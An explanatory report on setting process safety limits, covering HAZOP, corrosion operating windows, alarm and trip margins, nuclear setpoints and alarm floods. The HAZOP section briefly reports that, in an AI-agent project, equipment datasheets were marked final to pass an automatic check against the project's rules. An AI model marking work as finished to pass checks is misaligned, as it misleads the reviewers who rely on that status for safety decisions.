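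Teams can narrow the search by looking for faults that disable several protections at once. The NSW guidelines recommend a separate study of computer control systems. In such a study, a team might find that one failed circuit card would cut off several control and information channels. The guidelines also call for the team to review each drawing as a whole after going through it line by line, and they allow for a numerical reliability analysis of major risks.

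A third weakness is that ICI designed the method for large continuous plants in steady operation, where the intended temperature at a given point stays the same. In a batch process like Givaudan's, the intended temperature changes from step to step. Crawley says that teams in the 1980s often studied batch plants as if they were continuous and probably missed hazards as a result. The guide words need to be applied to each step of the procedure, and startup needs similar treatment. After a fatal accident in a batch process, Crawley and his co-author, Brian Tyler, included an example of this in the 2015 edition of their HAZOP guide and found that the original procedure was itself dangerous.

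Even a good team may not notice badly specified hardware. Crawley describes a drain fitted with a valve that was meant to let oil out and keep air out. Its spring was so strong that the oil could not push it open. The symbol on the drawing did not show the type of valve, so the team had little chance of spotting the error. He suggests a separate analysis of how each critical piece of equipment can fail. An undersized relief valve is similarly hard to spot, since a valve symbol does not show whether anyone has done the sizing calculation.

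The work is also tiring. The NSW guidelines advise keeping sessions to half a day where possible, and Crawley has seen a team's concentration collapse in less than five minutes. AI models can now do some of the drafting. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents produced a HAZOP for an ammonia plant with 67 deviations, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. Every entry still has the status "proposed", because no HAZOP team has met to review it. A reviewer also found that the project's equipment datasheets, which hold the kind of values that limits depend on, were marked as final to pass an automatic check. Under the project's rules, they should have remained drafts until someone checked them.

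## How are limits set for slow damage such as corrosion?

The limits described so far depend on a variable's value at one moment. The invented reactor's alarm sounds when the temperature reaches 136 °C, whatever the temperature was last month. But a corroding pipe loses metal gradually, and whether it bursts depends partly on the total loss over years, so it can wear out without any single reading looking alarming.

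Refineries manage slow damage by setting integrity operating windows, which are limits on process variables. Exceeding these limits for long enough damages equipment. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published its guidance on them, Recommended Practice 584, in 2014. The second edition, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), defines them in terms of deviations that last "for a predetermined period of time", so a window needs a duration as well as a value.

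Refineries were working on limits for slow damage before the guidance was published. According to Inspectioneering (2005), a trade journal, early operating windows were mostly used to control the process and keep products to specification. Soon after 2000, Shell's US refineries worked on windows that protect equipment as part of a safety programme.

### Why a small excursion can do more damage than a large one

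Sulfur compounds in crude oil corrode hot steel, a process called sulfidation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that it speeds up rapidly above 500 °F (260 °C), especially in carbon steel.

Suppose a hot pipe in a refinery normally loses 5 thousandths of an inch of its wall each year, and can lose 50 thousandths before it is too thin to use. It should last ten years. If the sulfur in the feed rises above its limit, the extra damage is:

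extra loss = (rate during the excursion − normal rate) × duration

The table compares two excursions, using invented corrosion rates.

| Excursion | Corrosion rate, thousandths of an inch per year | Duration | Extra loss, thousandths of an inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur slightly high | 15 | Six months | (15 − 5) × 0.5 = 5 |
| Sulfur very high | 100 | Two days | (100 − 5) × 2/365 = 0.5 |

The smaller, six-month excursion removes about ten times as much metal as the larger, two-day one, which would have to last 19 days to match it. An alarm on the sulfur reading alone would catch the larger excursion but might miss the smaller one if engineers had set the alarm high enough to avoid needless alerts.

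This calculation assumes that damage simply adds up, which is reasonable for a wall that thins evenly. It works less well for cracking, which may start only under particular conditions and then spread quickly.

### The three tiers

API's guidance sorts window limits into critical, standard and informational. The table below combines descriptions from Davis's *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program* with examples from a 2020 AIChE article by Jerold Danis, a corrosion engineer.

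| Tier | Speed of damage | Response | Who receives the warning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rapid, and could soon cause a leak | Operator acts immediately to bring the variable back | Control-room operator, usually through an alarm | Acidic water at the top of the distillation tower |
| Standard | Slower; harm follows if the excursion outlasts a set time | Staff plan a correction within that time | Operations staff and a reliability specialist, usually through an alert | More sulfur in the feed, where the equipment runs above 500 °F |
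| Informational | Long-term, often indirect | Specialists follow the trend and may change the inspection plan | Reliability and corrosion specialists | More nitrogen in the feed |

The examples come from crude distillation, the first main step in refining. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) describes a typical unit. A desalter removes salts and water from the crude oil, which then enters a tall column at about 675 °F and separates into streams with different boiling points. The lightest stream, called the overhead, leaves at the top.

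Chloride salts that get past the desalter can form hydrochloric acid, which corrodes equipment downstream. If the water in the overhead becomes too acidic, corrosion is fast enough to justify an alarm. The operator might check the pump that injects the neutraliser, then add more neutraliser or wash water.

When the feed contains extra sulfur, there is usually time to plan a response, such as changing the blend of crude oils. Nitrogen acts less directly, by helping to form ammonia, which can combine with chlorides to form ammonium chloride salts. These salts can corrode small pits into the metal. Operators can't readily control how much nitrogen arrives in the feed, so specialists track it and check for problems later.

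The response to crossing a limit depends on the equipment's risk as well as the limit's tier. Inspenet's *Integrity Operation Scenario (IOW) API RP 584*, a summary of the second edition, explains that a standard limit on high-risk equipment may need an alarm and a prepared response from the operator. On low-risk equipment, an alert to supervisors or specialists may be enough.

Companies also interpret the tiers differently. In AFPM's *Question 21*, from a 2017 discussion among refiners, the consultant Brant Aggus reported that a critical limit requires an immediate response at some refineries but allows 24 to 48 hours at others. He said standard limits allow about a week, and informational limits concern effects over months or years. Davis adds that some companies call critical limits "safe operating limits", which gives that phrase another meaning. In this report's terms, a critical limit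 is close to a not-to-exceed limit, while a standard limit is more like an operating limit with a deadline.

Aggus recommends using the same severity levels for both kinds of limit, so that operators and engineers don't confuse them. He would treat exceeding a vessel's maximum allowable working pressure as a critical integrity excursion. API generally leaves design pressures and temperatures outside its windows, but it also wants companies to manage all their limits in a common system. That seems sensible, provided the system keeps the durations, because an operator needs to know whether to act now or by next week.

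Operating windows don't suit every kind of damage. API gives the example of chloride cracking at low drains during startup. Plants prevent it by draining and drying the equipment beforehand, and a limit on routine operation would do little to help.

### Why an excursion should change the next inspection

Refineries can't inspect every part of every pipe all the time, so many use risk-based inspection. This method calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a failure by its consequence (Al Maqbali, 2023, *Linking IOWs to RBI*). Inspectors can then concentrate on the equipment with the highest risk.

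The probability depends on how the plant runs. According to the AIChE article, a risk-based assessment covers the time until the next turnaround, a planned maintenance shutdown, and the operating run that follows, and it assumes certain operating conditions throughout. The windows are meant to keep actual conditions close enough to those assumptions for the inspection plan to remain valid.

Suppose the refinery plans to inspect the invented pipe after five years, halfway through its expected life. If the sulfur returns to normal after six months, the pipe will have lost one year of its ten-year life, and the inspection will still come in time. If the sulfur stays high, the pipe will become too thin after 50 ÷ 15 years, or three years and four months, which is 20 months before the inspection.

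Inspectors therefore need to be told about excursions even after operators have corrected them. If water in the overhead was acidic for a time, they might check the piping it reached for localised corrosion. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) recommends that engineers assess whether equipment is still fit for service after it has operated in the outermost zone.

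#### The Richmond pipe

On 6 August 2012, a pipe carrying hot oil ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a large vapour cloud engulfed workers. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) traced the failure to sulfidation corrosion. The sulfur content of the refinery's crude had risen by nearly 85 per cent since 1984, but the blended feed stayed within the unit's design basis for sulfur. In 1991, the refinery also shut down equipment that removed hydrogen sulfide, the most aggressive sulfur compound, from the oil in this line. The temperature of the oil drawn into the line rose from 625 °F in 1992 to 680 °F in 2002.

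The wall of the section that burst was originally 0.322 inches thick. It lost about 33 per cent of that thickness in the 26 years to 2002, and another 57 per cent near the rupture in the next ten. The loss averaged about 4 thousandths of an inch a year before 2002 and 18 thousandths afterwards. At the earlier rate, the metal left in 2002 would have taken about 50 years to corrode away.

These figures cannot separate the effect of sulfur from that of temperature. The steel also contained very little silicon, and IChemE reports that such steel can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with plenty of it. The low silicon content helps explain why the section thinned more than its neighbours, but not why the thinning sped up, since the silicon content did not change.

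Chevron's reviews of new crude oils covered general operating problems but not sulfidation, and the company did not adjust its corrosion monitoring as sulfur levels rose. The unit's hazard analysis considered a leak or rupture in the line but did not list corrosion as a possible cause. A standard limit on sulfur or temperature, with a compulsory inspection when it was exceeded, might have led someone to measure the pipe again.

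An informational limit would probably have added little, because Chevron's specialists already knew about the problem. In 2002, an employee noticed the higher temperature and recommended more inspections. The unit's inspector then found the thinning and recommended an upgrade at the next shutdown, in 2007. At that shutdown, the refinery replaced the piping downstream of a pump but left this section in place without measuring it again. CSB counted at least six recommendations for more inspection or better steel in the decade before the rupture, none of which management carried out.

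#### When the assumptions are wrong from the start

After a 2010 accident at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, CSB found that inspectors had repeatedly assumed that the heat exchangers were running at their design conditions. They therefore wrongly ruled out high-temperature hydrogen attack, in which hydrogen weakens hot steel. CSB also found that the refinery's later programmes for hazard analysis, damage reviews and integrity operating windows were too poorly coordinated to ensure that staff identified and evaluated effective safeguards.

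The industry's limit for hydrogen attack is the Nelson curve, which gives the highest temperature considered safe for a given steel and hydrogen pressure. Aggus suggests a critical alarm when equipment comes within 25 or 50 °F of it. But CSB (2014) reported that hydrogen attack had occurred below the carbon steel curve in at least eight other refinery incidents, so the outermost limit was itself wrong, as it was at Givaudan.

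The assumptions need continual updating, and Al Maqbali says it is challenging to update inspection analyses when conditions change. *RBI-IOWs integrated approach to risk assessment* (2022) proposes adjusting inspection plans based on real-time monitoring. It reports good results from one section of a Sasol plant in Augusta, Italy, but a single case is little evidence about failures that can take decades to develop.

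### Why windows are hard to maintain

Sensors can report temperature continuously, but refineries often need laboratory samples to measure contaminants and acidity. If staff sample once a week, a two-day excursion can begin and end unnoticed. A longer one can continue for most of a week before the next sample, which the laboratory then needs time to analyse. This delay hardly matters for a standard sulfur limit, but it could defeat the purpose of a critical limit for acidic water in the overhead.

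The AIChE article therefore advises refineries to install the sampling points for critical limits first. Some refineries have to wait for the next turnaround, because their rules do not allow the necessary hot work, such as welding, while the unit is running. Staff also need a baseline to know what is normal. Some refiners want at least 12 readings, which would take 12 weeks with weekly samples, or four weeks if they temporarily take three a week. The sampling adds to the laboratory's workload, and managers may want to reduce it. The article suggests that this may be reasonable after perhaps two years, if everyone involved takes part in the decision and the refinery handles it through management of change.

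Continuous measurement can fail too. Before a pipe failed at Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery in 2002, the line's temperature had risen by more than 170 °F over the unit's life. In the last two years, the temperature exceeded the measuring device's range, so investigators could not determine how hot the line had become.

A single unit can also generate more data on its windows than people can follow. The AIChE article recommends notifying staff about critical and standard limits only when a variable goes outside them, and reviewing all the windows together at least once a quarter. Aggus would leave informational limits to engineers and their own monitoring tools, because operators tend to see alarms on them as a nuisance. Operators may already have too many alarms, as a later section describes.

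Even well-chosen windows can fall into disuse. Hall observed that companies often define them without setting up a full programme to manage them, and that those with a programme fail to sustain it. *Potholes on the Road to IOW Implementation* (Reynolds, 2020) describes pitfalls at every stage, from creating the windows to managing them years later. API added an annex on barriers to implementation in the second edition of its guidance.

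Finding no damage during inspections is not enough reason to drop a window, because the window may be preventing the damage or the inspectors may have measured in the wrong place. The Richmond line had 24 permanent monitoring points, but none on the section that burst. Refineries usually put such points on elbows and other fittings, which tend to contain more silicon and corrode more slowly than some straight pipe. At Salt Lake City, Chevron had monitored the line for 30 years in compliance with industry standards, but the spot that failed was corroding five times as fast as the places Chevron measured.

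## How wide should the margins between limits be?

A margin has to give the operator or the trip enough time to act. Engineers can calculate the smallest margin that allows this. A wider margin adds protection but also causes more needless shutdowns.

### Working inward from the safe limit

Engineers calculate the trip limit first, because the alarm limit depends on it. The margin between the trip limit and the safe limit has to cover the measurement error, the rise in the process variable while the trip is acting, and the further rise afterwards (the overshoot).

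trip = safe limit − (error + rate of rise × trip response time + overshoot)

Suppose the invented reactor's sensor can be wrong by 2 °C, the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C per minute, the trip takes 2 minutes to act and the overshoot is 4 °C. The trip should be set at 150 − (2 + 0.5 × 2 + 4) = 143 °C. In the worst case, the mixture is already at 145 °C when the sensor reads 143 °C. It reaches 146 °C while the trip is acting and peaks at 150 °C.

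The alarm needs enough room for the operator:

alarm = trip − (error + rate of rise × operator response time)

If the operator has 10 minutes, this gives 143 − (2 + 5) = 136 °C. The formula has no separate term for overshoot, so the 10 minutes must include the time the temperature takes to stop rising after the operator opens a valve.

The alarm formula also allows for an error in only one sensor. The reactor's alarm and trip use different sensors, so the alarm sensor could read 2 °C low while the trip sensor reads 2 °C high. The alarm would then sound at a true temperature of 138 °C and the trip would act at 141 °C, only six minutes later. Designers may accept that risk because the likely result is an unnecessary shutdown rather than an accident.

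The fuel tank limits described earlier come from a similar calculation. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* assumes that the floating-roof tank fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. It allows two minutes for the trip to stop the flow, during which 40 cubic metres enter and the level rises 0.08 m. It allows five minutes for the alarm, or another 0.2 m. The guidance calls the 0.08 m a bare minimum and says a site may need to add more for surges and thermal expansion. It includes no separate allowance for error in the level gauge.

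The two-minute and five-minute figures are assumptions about a well-designed system. The company that owns the tank without a trip had better evidence, because it timed its staff in emergency exercises. It then applied a cautious 10 minutes to all its tanks.

### When an alarm cannot do the job

The result depends heavily on the rate of rise. With the other figures unchanged, the reactor's limits would be:

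| Fastest rise, °C per minute | Trip, °C | Alarm, °C | Is the alarm usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 143 | 136 | Yes |
| 1 | 142 | 130 | Yes |
| 2 | 140 | 118 | No, it is inside the normal range of 100 to 120 °C |

At 2 °C per minute, an alarm at 118 °C would sound during routine production, and operators would learn to ignore it. Raising it to 124 °C would stop that but leave only seven minutes to respond. The plant could keep such an alarm to help the operator but could not rely on it for protection. The automatic trip at 140 °C has to provide that, and it still can because it is 20 degrees above the normal range.

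If the temperature rises at r °C per minute, the trip is at 144 − 2r °C and the alarm is at 142 − 12r °C. A change in r moves the alarm six times as far as the trip because people respond much more slowly than equipment. The alarm reaches the top of the normal range when r is about 1.8.

The rate is also the hardest number to know. It should be the fastest that any credible failure could cause, and the HAZOP's list of causes is a good starting point. Reactions that give off heat usually speed up as they get hotter, so the rate near the trip may be much higher than at 120 °C. HSE expects plants to show that their protection can handle the most extreme case, including the worst mixture the vessel could contain.

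### Process safety time

Engineers often think about margins in minutes rather than degrees. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines process safety time as starting at the original failure. If the reactor loses its coolant at 120 °C and immediately starts warming by 0.5 °C per minute, it takes 60 minutes to reach 150 °C, or 15 minutes at 2 °C per minute.

Most of that time passes before the trip can begin. Ed Marszal, who sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, explained why in a Kenexis podcast in January 2025. His example is a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, then the mixture takes time to warm, and then so does the metal sleeve around the sensor. The trip cannot begin until the sensor reaches the setpoint, but the time is officially counted from when the pump stopped.

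In the invented reactor, at the slower rate, 46 of the 60 minutes pass before the temperature reaches 143 °C. Possible sensor error takes up four of the remaining 14 minutes and the overshoot takes up eight, which leaves the equipment exactly the two minutes it needs to respond. Comparing that two-minute response with the full 60-minute process safety time would make the trip's margin look much larger than it is.

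Marszal said the committee planned to base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which starts when the sensor reaches the trip point. Some engineers already measure process safety time from that point, including Dearden (2022) in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, partly because the time of the original failure may be unknown. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, measure it from the alarm setpoint. A process safety time quoted without its starting point could therefore run from the original failure, the alarm setpoint or the trip point.

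Akintoye and Harrow, two engineers at Amec Foster Wheeler, first estimate the time between an alarm and the hazard by dividing the distance between them by the rate of change. They then check the estimate with a simulation of the plant, because real rates are seldom constant. They applied this method to a distillation column in a para-xylene plant. Its pressure was normally 0.6 bar above atmospheric, the setpoint was 0.9 bar and the vessel's limit was 5.3 bar, so the setpoint was almost 15 times as far from the limit as from the normal pressure.

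The pressure alarm could not count as a safety layer, despite its seemingly generous margin. When the engineers simulated a closed valve at the top of the column, the pressure reached the limit in much less than the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA recommends as a minimum for such an alarm. The alarms for a hot compressor and a falling liquid level also fell short of that minimum in simulations. Moving the pressure alarm would hardly have helped, because only 0.3 bar separated it from normal operation.

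A plant can sometimes gain time by measuring a different variable. HSE advises detecting the loss of a service such as cooling as directly as possible, for example by measuring the flow of cooling water instead of checking whether the pump has stopped. In the faster version of the reactor, a low-flow alarm would sound as soon as the coolant failed. If the mixture was then at 120 °C, the operator would have about 10 minutes before the trip at 140 °C, which is just enough. The alarm would not help with a fault that left the coolant flowing, such as a feed valve stuck open.

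#### Allowing for equipment that slows down

A trip's response time is the sum of the times taken by its sensor, logic and valve. A table in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining trade magazine, gives 5 to 40 seconds for a temperature sensor in a metal sleeve, about a second for the logic, and 0.5 to 1 second per inch of diameter for an air-operated valve. The reactor's two minutes are long by comparison, but they include the time emergency cooling needs to take effect.

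Parts also get slower with age. Deposits build up on sensors and make valves stick. Dearden models the simplest case as steady growth:

response time at end of service = response time when new × (1 + yearly growth × years)

He suggests assuming that response time grows by 2 per cent a year for valves and sensors in clean service, and by 10 per cent where fouling is likely and the plant has no data of its own. After 10 years at 10 per cent, the reactor's two-minute response would take four minutes. The worst-case peak would then be 151 °C at the slower rate of rise and 154 °C at the faster rate. The calculation should therefore use the slowest response the plant will accept before repairing or replacing the parts.

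Many engineers instead follow a rule of thumb that a trip should respond in less than half the time available. Marszal says this is unnecessary and that the trip only has to be fast enough. Dearden calls the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the trip's design and how long it will be in service. He calculates that the rule is equivalent to assuming that response time grows by 10 per cent a year for 10 years, which is far too much for a simple electrical switch but possibly right for a valve in dirty service. Dearden's approach seems better, though he admits that the growth figures are uncertain and wants plants to replace them with test results.

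### Deadbands and delays

Readings fluctuate even when the process is steady. If the reactor's temperature hovered around 136 °C, an alarm that sounded and cleared at that temperature would do so repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. A deadband prevents this by making the alarm clear at a different value from the one that triggers it. With a deadband of 2 °C, the reactor's alarm sounds at 136 °C and clears only when the reading falls below 134 °C.

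The deadband should be larger than the noise in the signal but much smaller than the gap between normal operation and the alarm. A quiz from ISA, the International Society of Automation, describes a pressure signal with slightly under 2 per cent noise and a normal value 10 per cent below the alarm. The correct deadband is 2 per cent, because 1 per cent would probably let the alarm chatter and 10 per cent would keep it on until the pressure had fallen below its normal value. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists EEMUA's recommended starting points: 1 per cent for temperature, 2 per cent for pressure and level, and 5 per cent for flow. Plants then need to adjust these to the actual signal.

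An on-delay prevents brief spikes from setting off an alarm by keeping it silent unless the reading stays past the limit for a set time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a specification for industrial software, gives the example of an electric motor, which draws a large current for a moment when it starts.

A deadband on a high alarm doesn't reduce the time the operator has to respond, because it affects only when the alarm clears. An on-delay does reduce it. A one-minute delay uses up 0.5 °C of the reactor's margin at the slower rate and 2 °C at the faster one, so it belongs in the alarm formula as part of the response time. It is easy to leave out because, in the sequence that ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) follows, engineers choose deadbands and delays after the alarm setpoint. Anyone who later adds a delay to quieten a noisy alarm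 needs to check that the operator still has enough time.

### How nuclear plants calculate a setpoint

The reactor calculation took the 2 °C measurement error as given. The US nuclear industry has a formal method for working out such a figure, set out in ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (ISA-67.04.01, 2018, reaffirmed 2025). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorses this standard in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), but plants may use another method if they can justify it.

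Engineers need the method because measurements contain error. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), an earlier draft of the guide, distinguishes the setpoint, a fixed number that engineers choose, from the trippoint, the true value of the variable when the trip acts. The trippoint varies unpredictably because the measurement error does, so engineers choose a setpoint that makes an acceptable trippoint very likely.

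The method separates the behaviour of the process from the error in the instruments. Applied to the invented chemical reactor, its terms are:

| Nuclear term | Meaning | Invented reactor, °C |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Value the variable must not pass | 150 |
| Analytical limit | True value by which the safety analysis assumes the trip has been triggered | 150 − (1 + 4) = 145 |
| Limiting trip setpoint | Analytical limit less the total instrument error | 145 − 2 = 143 |
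| Nominal trip setpoint | Value that technicians actually set, with any extra margin | 143 here, since there is no extra margin |

#### Combining the errors

An instrument has several sources of error, and they are unlikely all to be at their worst in the same direction at once. If the errors are random and independent, engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. They simply add an error that always pushes the reading the same way, called a bias:

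total error = √(a² + b² + …) + bias

Suppose the reactor's sensor has a random error of 1.2 °C and its electronics drift by up to 0.9 °C between calibrations. The sensor also reads up to 0.5 °C low because its metal sleeve loses heat. The total is √(1.44 + 0.81) + 0.5 = 2.0 °C. Adding all three directly would give 2.6 °C and lower the trip to 142.4 °C.

The smaller margin is justified only if the random errors are independent. If hot weather affected both the sensor and the electronics, their errors would tend to grow together, and engineers would have to add them directly or use another suitable method.

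Each random term must also meet the 95/95 criterion, which means engineers must be 95 per cent confident that the range they choose covers at least 95 per cent of the errors. A few calibration records are not enough to show this, so the 2018 standard lets engineers use a bounding estimate instead if they document its basis.

NRC describes a long-running discussion with industry about how to add up instrument drift over time. Suppose a manufacturer says that a transmitter drifts by up to 0.25 per cent of its range in six months, but the plant calibrates it only every 24 months. Over those four six-month periods, the total is 1 per cent if the drift continues in one direction, but the square-root method gives only 0.5 per cent if the drift in each period is independent. On an instrument with a range of 200 °C, that is the difference between 2 °C and 1 °C. The best way to decide is to use the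 plant's own calibration records, which show whether its instruments drift steadily or randomly.

#### Checking the setpoint later

Technicians periodically test the instrument to see where it actually trips. At older nuclear plants, they compared the result with an "allowable value" in the plant's operating licence documents. For the reactor, this might be 143.9 °C, the setpoint plus the expected drift. But many plants had set these values without a consistent analysis of all the errors.

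The NRC now uses the as-found tolerance, a band on both sides of the setpoint, as its benchmark. For the reactor, the band might run from 142.1 to 143.9 °C. An instrument that trips at 141 °C would pass the old one-sided test because it errs in the safe direction. It fails the newer test, and staff must investigate before returning it to service, because an instrument whose trip point has moved further than expected may be faulty.

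Under the 2018 standard, engineers should estimate drift cautiously when they set both the margin and the test band. The cautious estimate is large for the margin, to guard against underestimating the error, but small for the test band, because a large estimate could hide a failing instrument.

The NRC adopted these practices after plants had allowed too little for drift and for changes in operating conditions. Some may have run outside their licence limits as a result. When plants introduced formal setpoint programmes, they found that the values in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineers' calculations.

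A chemical plant may not have the data for a full 95/95 analysis, and not every setpoint needs one. Even the nuclear standard allows less rigorous methods for less important setpoints. But any plant can list its sources of error, state which ones it assumes are independent, and check its instruments against the result.

### What a wide margin costs

A margin of 20 degrees can be worse than one of a few degrees because it puts the trip closer to the normal range, where it will act on more disturbances that the control loop or the operator would have corrected. Each unnecessary trip loses output, and the restart has its own dangers, which a later section describes. A lower setpoint that causes one extra shutdown a year improves safety only if it prevents more harm than the extra restart is likely to cause.

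Wide margins also reduce usable capacity. The company that used 10 minutes for all its fuel tanks stops filling its example tank 1.2 m below the overfill level, leaving about 540 cubic metres of capacity unused. Filling of the floating-roof tank stops 0.48 m below the overfill level, leaving about 240 cubic metres unused. The larger margin may well be worthwhile because the first tank relies on people to stop the flow, but the company loses that capacity every time it fills the tank.

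Plants can reduce false trips without reducing protection. More accurate sensors and faster valves shrink the terms in the formula. Some plants use three sensors and trip only when at least two read past the limit, so one faulty sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown.

A calculated delay before a trip can help too. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, describes a steam system at a British refinery where a needless trip could have set off a cascade of other shutdowns. Water sprays cool the steam to 230 °C before it enters old carbon steel pipes rated to 280 °C. If one of the two water supplies failed, the control system might compensate by increasing the other, but an instant trip at 280 °C would leave no time for this.

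The steam heats the pipe wall slowly, so the steam can exceed 280 °C for a few minutes before the metal does. Gould's simulation, in PTQ, modelled the failure of one supply with no corrective action by the control system. The steam passed 280 °C after 44 seconds, but the pipe wall took almost seven minutes to reach that temperature. He therefore proposed a trip at 280 °C with a five-minute delay. This left 72 seconds to complete the trip, which would take an estimated 15 to 60 seconds.

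That delay would be too long if both supplies failed, because the wall would reach 280 °C in just over five minutes. Gould therefore added an instant trip at 400 °C. The steam would reach that temperature after 3 minutes 47 seconds, leaving 79 seconds before the wall reached 280 °C. He could not set the instant trip much lower, because the steam peaks at 393 °C when only one supply fails, and a trip below that peak would defeat the purpose of the delay. Both trips leave little time to spare against the slowest estimate, so the scheme depends on the simulation being right and the valve staying fast.

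### Why production pressure uses up margin

A narrower margin brings extra output or fewer interruptions every day, while a wider one helps only in an emergency, which a plant can go years without having. A manager who narrows a margin will therefore usually see good results.

Several changes that each look reasonable can together remove the margins, even if nobody decides to exceed the safe limit. Suppose the reactor's managers raise the upper operating limit from 120 to 128 °C to speed up production. The alarm at 136 °C now sounds more often, so somebody moves it to 140 °C. That leaves the operator two minutes to respond instead of 10, and more disturbances reach the trip. After several costly shutdowns, the managers raise the trip to 146 °C. The worst-case peak is now 146 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 153 °C, which is above the safe limit.

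A plant can also lose margin without changing any setpoint. If a higher feed rate doubles the fastest possible temperature rise to 1 °C per minute, the alarm at 136 °C gives the operator only five minutes to respond, and the temperature can reach 151 °C even with the trip at 143 °C. The refinery that OSHA cited for raising throughput without reviewing the hazards took this kind of risk.

Ogle and Walters want companies to guard against the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from the rules because nothing has gone wrong so far, when they document and communicate their limits. A setpoint alone gives little protection, because a manager can always argue that another two degrees will make no difference. If the table also records the error, rate, response time and overshoot behind each setpoint, the manager has to say which of them has changed.

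If the company fits a faster valve and cuts the trip's response time from two minutes to one, it can raise the trip limit by 0.5 °C at the slower rate of rise, or by 2 °C at the faster one, without losing protection. The NRC allows for this kind of change at nuclear plants. Once it has approved a plant's setpoint control programme, including the method of calculation, the plant may revise individual setpoints without amending its licence each time.

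## Can operators act on alarms in time?

The invented reactor's alarm gives its operator 10 minutes to act before the trip. That calculation assumes the operator has nothing else to deal with. But a serious fault often sets off many alarms together, and the operator has to find the one that matters.

### What makes a signal an alarm

The ISA-18.2 definition, as exida explains it, implies three tests for a proposed alarm. There must be something specific for the operator to do, a harmful consequence if nobody does it, and enough time to do it.

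The international standard IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides the operator's part into detecting the alarm, diagnosing the problem and responding. The operator has to complete all three steps within the allowable response time, which must end early enough for the response to keep the variable from reaching the value at which the consequence occurs.

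Signals that fail the tests may still be useful in another form. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* sorts them by whether the condition is abnormal and whether the operator must act. An abnormal condition that needs no action is an alert. An expected event that needs action, such as a batch waiting for its next ingredient, is a prompt, and an expected event that needs no action is a message.

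These standards are voluntary, but Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reports that insurers and regulators regard ISA-18.2 as recognised good engineering practice. A plant that ignores the standard may therefore have to defend that choice to an OSHA inspector.

### How alarms justify themselves

Modern control systems make alarms easy to add, so plants tend to accumulate them. In a review called rationalization, a team applies the three tests to each alarm. The table shows how a team might judge five candidate alarms for the reactor.

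| Candidate | What the operator would do | If nobody acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 120 °C | Usually nothing, because the control loop adds coolant | Usually a poorer product | Reject; show the trend on the screen |
| Temperature above 136 °C | Find the cause; reduce or stop the feed | The trip acts, or the reaction runs away if the trip fails | Keep, with high priority |
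| Temperature above 138 °C | Same as at 136 °C | Same as at 136 °C | Reject as a duplicate |
| Coolant flow low | Start the spare pump | The temperature climbs towards 136 °C | Keep, because it gives earlier warning |
| Coolant pump stopped on schedule | Nothing | Nothing | Record as a message |

The team chooses a setpoint and a priority for each alarm it keeps. It then removes the rejected alarms from the control system and documents its reasons.

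### How many alarms one person can handle

The best-known benchmarks come from EEMUA, which first published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 with input from HSE. The automation company ABB summarises the main targets. In steady operation, an operator should receive less than one alarm every 10 minutes on average. After a major upset, fewer than 10 should arrive in the first 10 minutes. About 5 per cent of alarms should have high priority and 15 per cent medium priority.

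ISA-18.2 uses a similar threshold for an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. According to IChemE, a flood begins when the rate exceeds 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ends when it drops below five. The standard recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1 per cent of the time, measured over at least 30 days. Company targets for the average rate are often slightly looser than EEMUA's. Emerson, another automation company, gives a typical target of one or two alarms every 10 minutes, with action required above three.

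These numbers are based on an estimate of how fast people can work. The ASM Consortium, an industry group that studies abnormal situations, holds that a person can analyse and react to at most about 10 alarms in 10 minutes. This is a rule of thumb, and the true figure varies with the plant and the person. Ten alarms with one obvious cause may be easier to handle than three unrelated ones. The threshold also allows more alarms than the margin calculation for the reactor, which gives the operator 10 minutes for a single alarm. Nine such alarms in 10 minutes would not officially count as a flood, but an operator could not respond fully to each one.

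### How much protection an operator's response counts for

Companies often decide whether they have enough safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The method multiplies the frequency of a fault by the probability that each protection fails when needed:

accident frequency = fault frequency × P(operator response fails) × P(trip fails)

Suppose the reactor loses its coolant once every 10 years, the operator fails to respond properly one time in 10, and the trip fails one time in 100. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. If we don't count on the operator to respond, it is once in 1,000 years.

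Analysts usually credit an operator's response with reducing risk by no more than this factor of 10. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* explains that a company claiming more must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, with a formal reliability rating. Such a rating would be hard to demonstrate for a system that includes a person working under stress.

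Even the factor of 10 applies only if the alarm is independent. The alarm must not rely on a part whose failure started the accident or disabled another protection that the analysis counts. The reactor's alarm shares a sensor with the control loop, so the analyst cannot credit the alarm when the reactor overheats because that sensor reads low. An analyst also should not count on an operator to correct an accident that began with the same operator's mistake.

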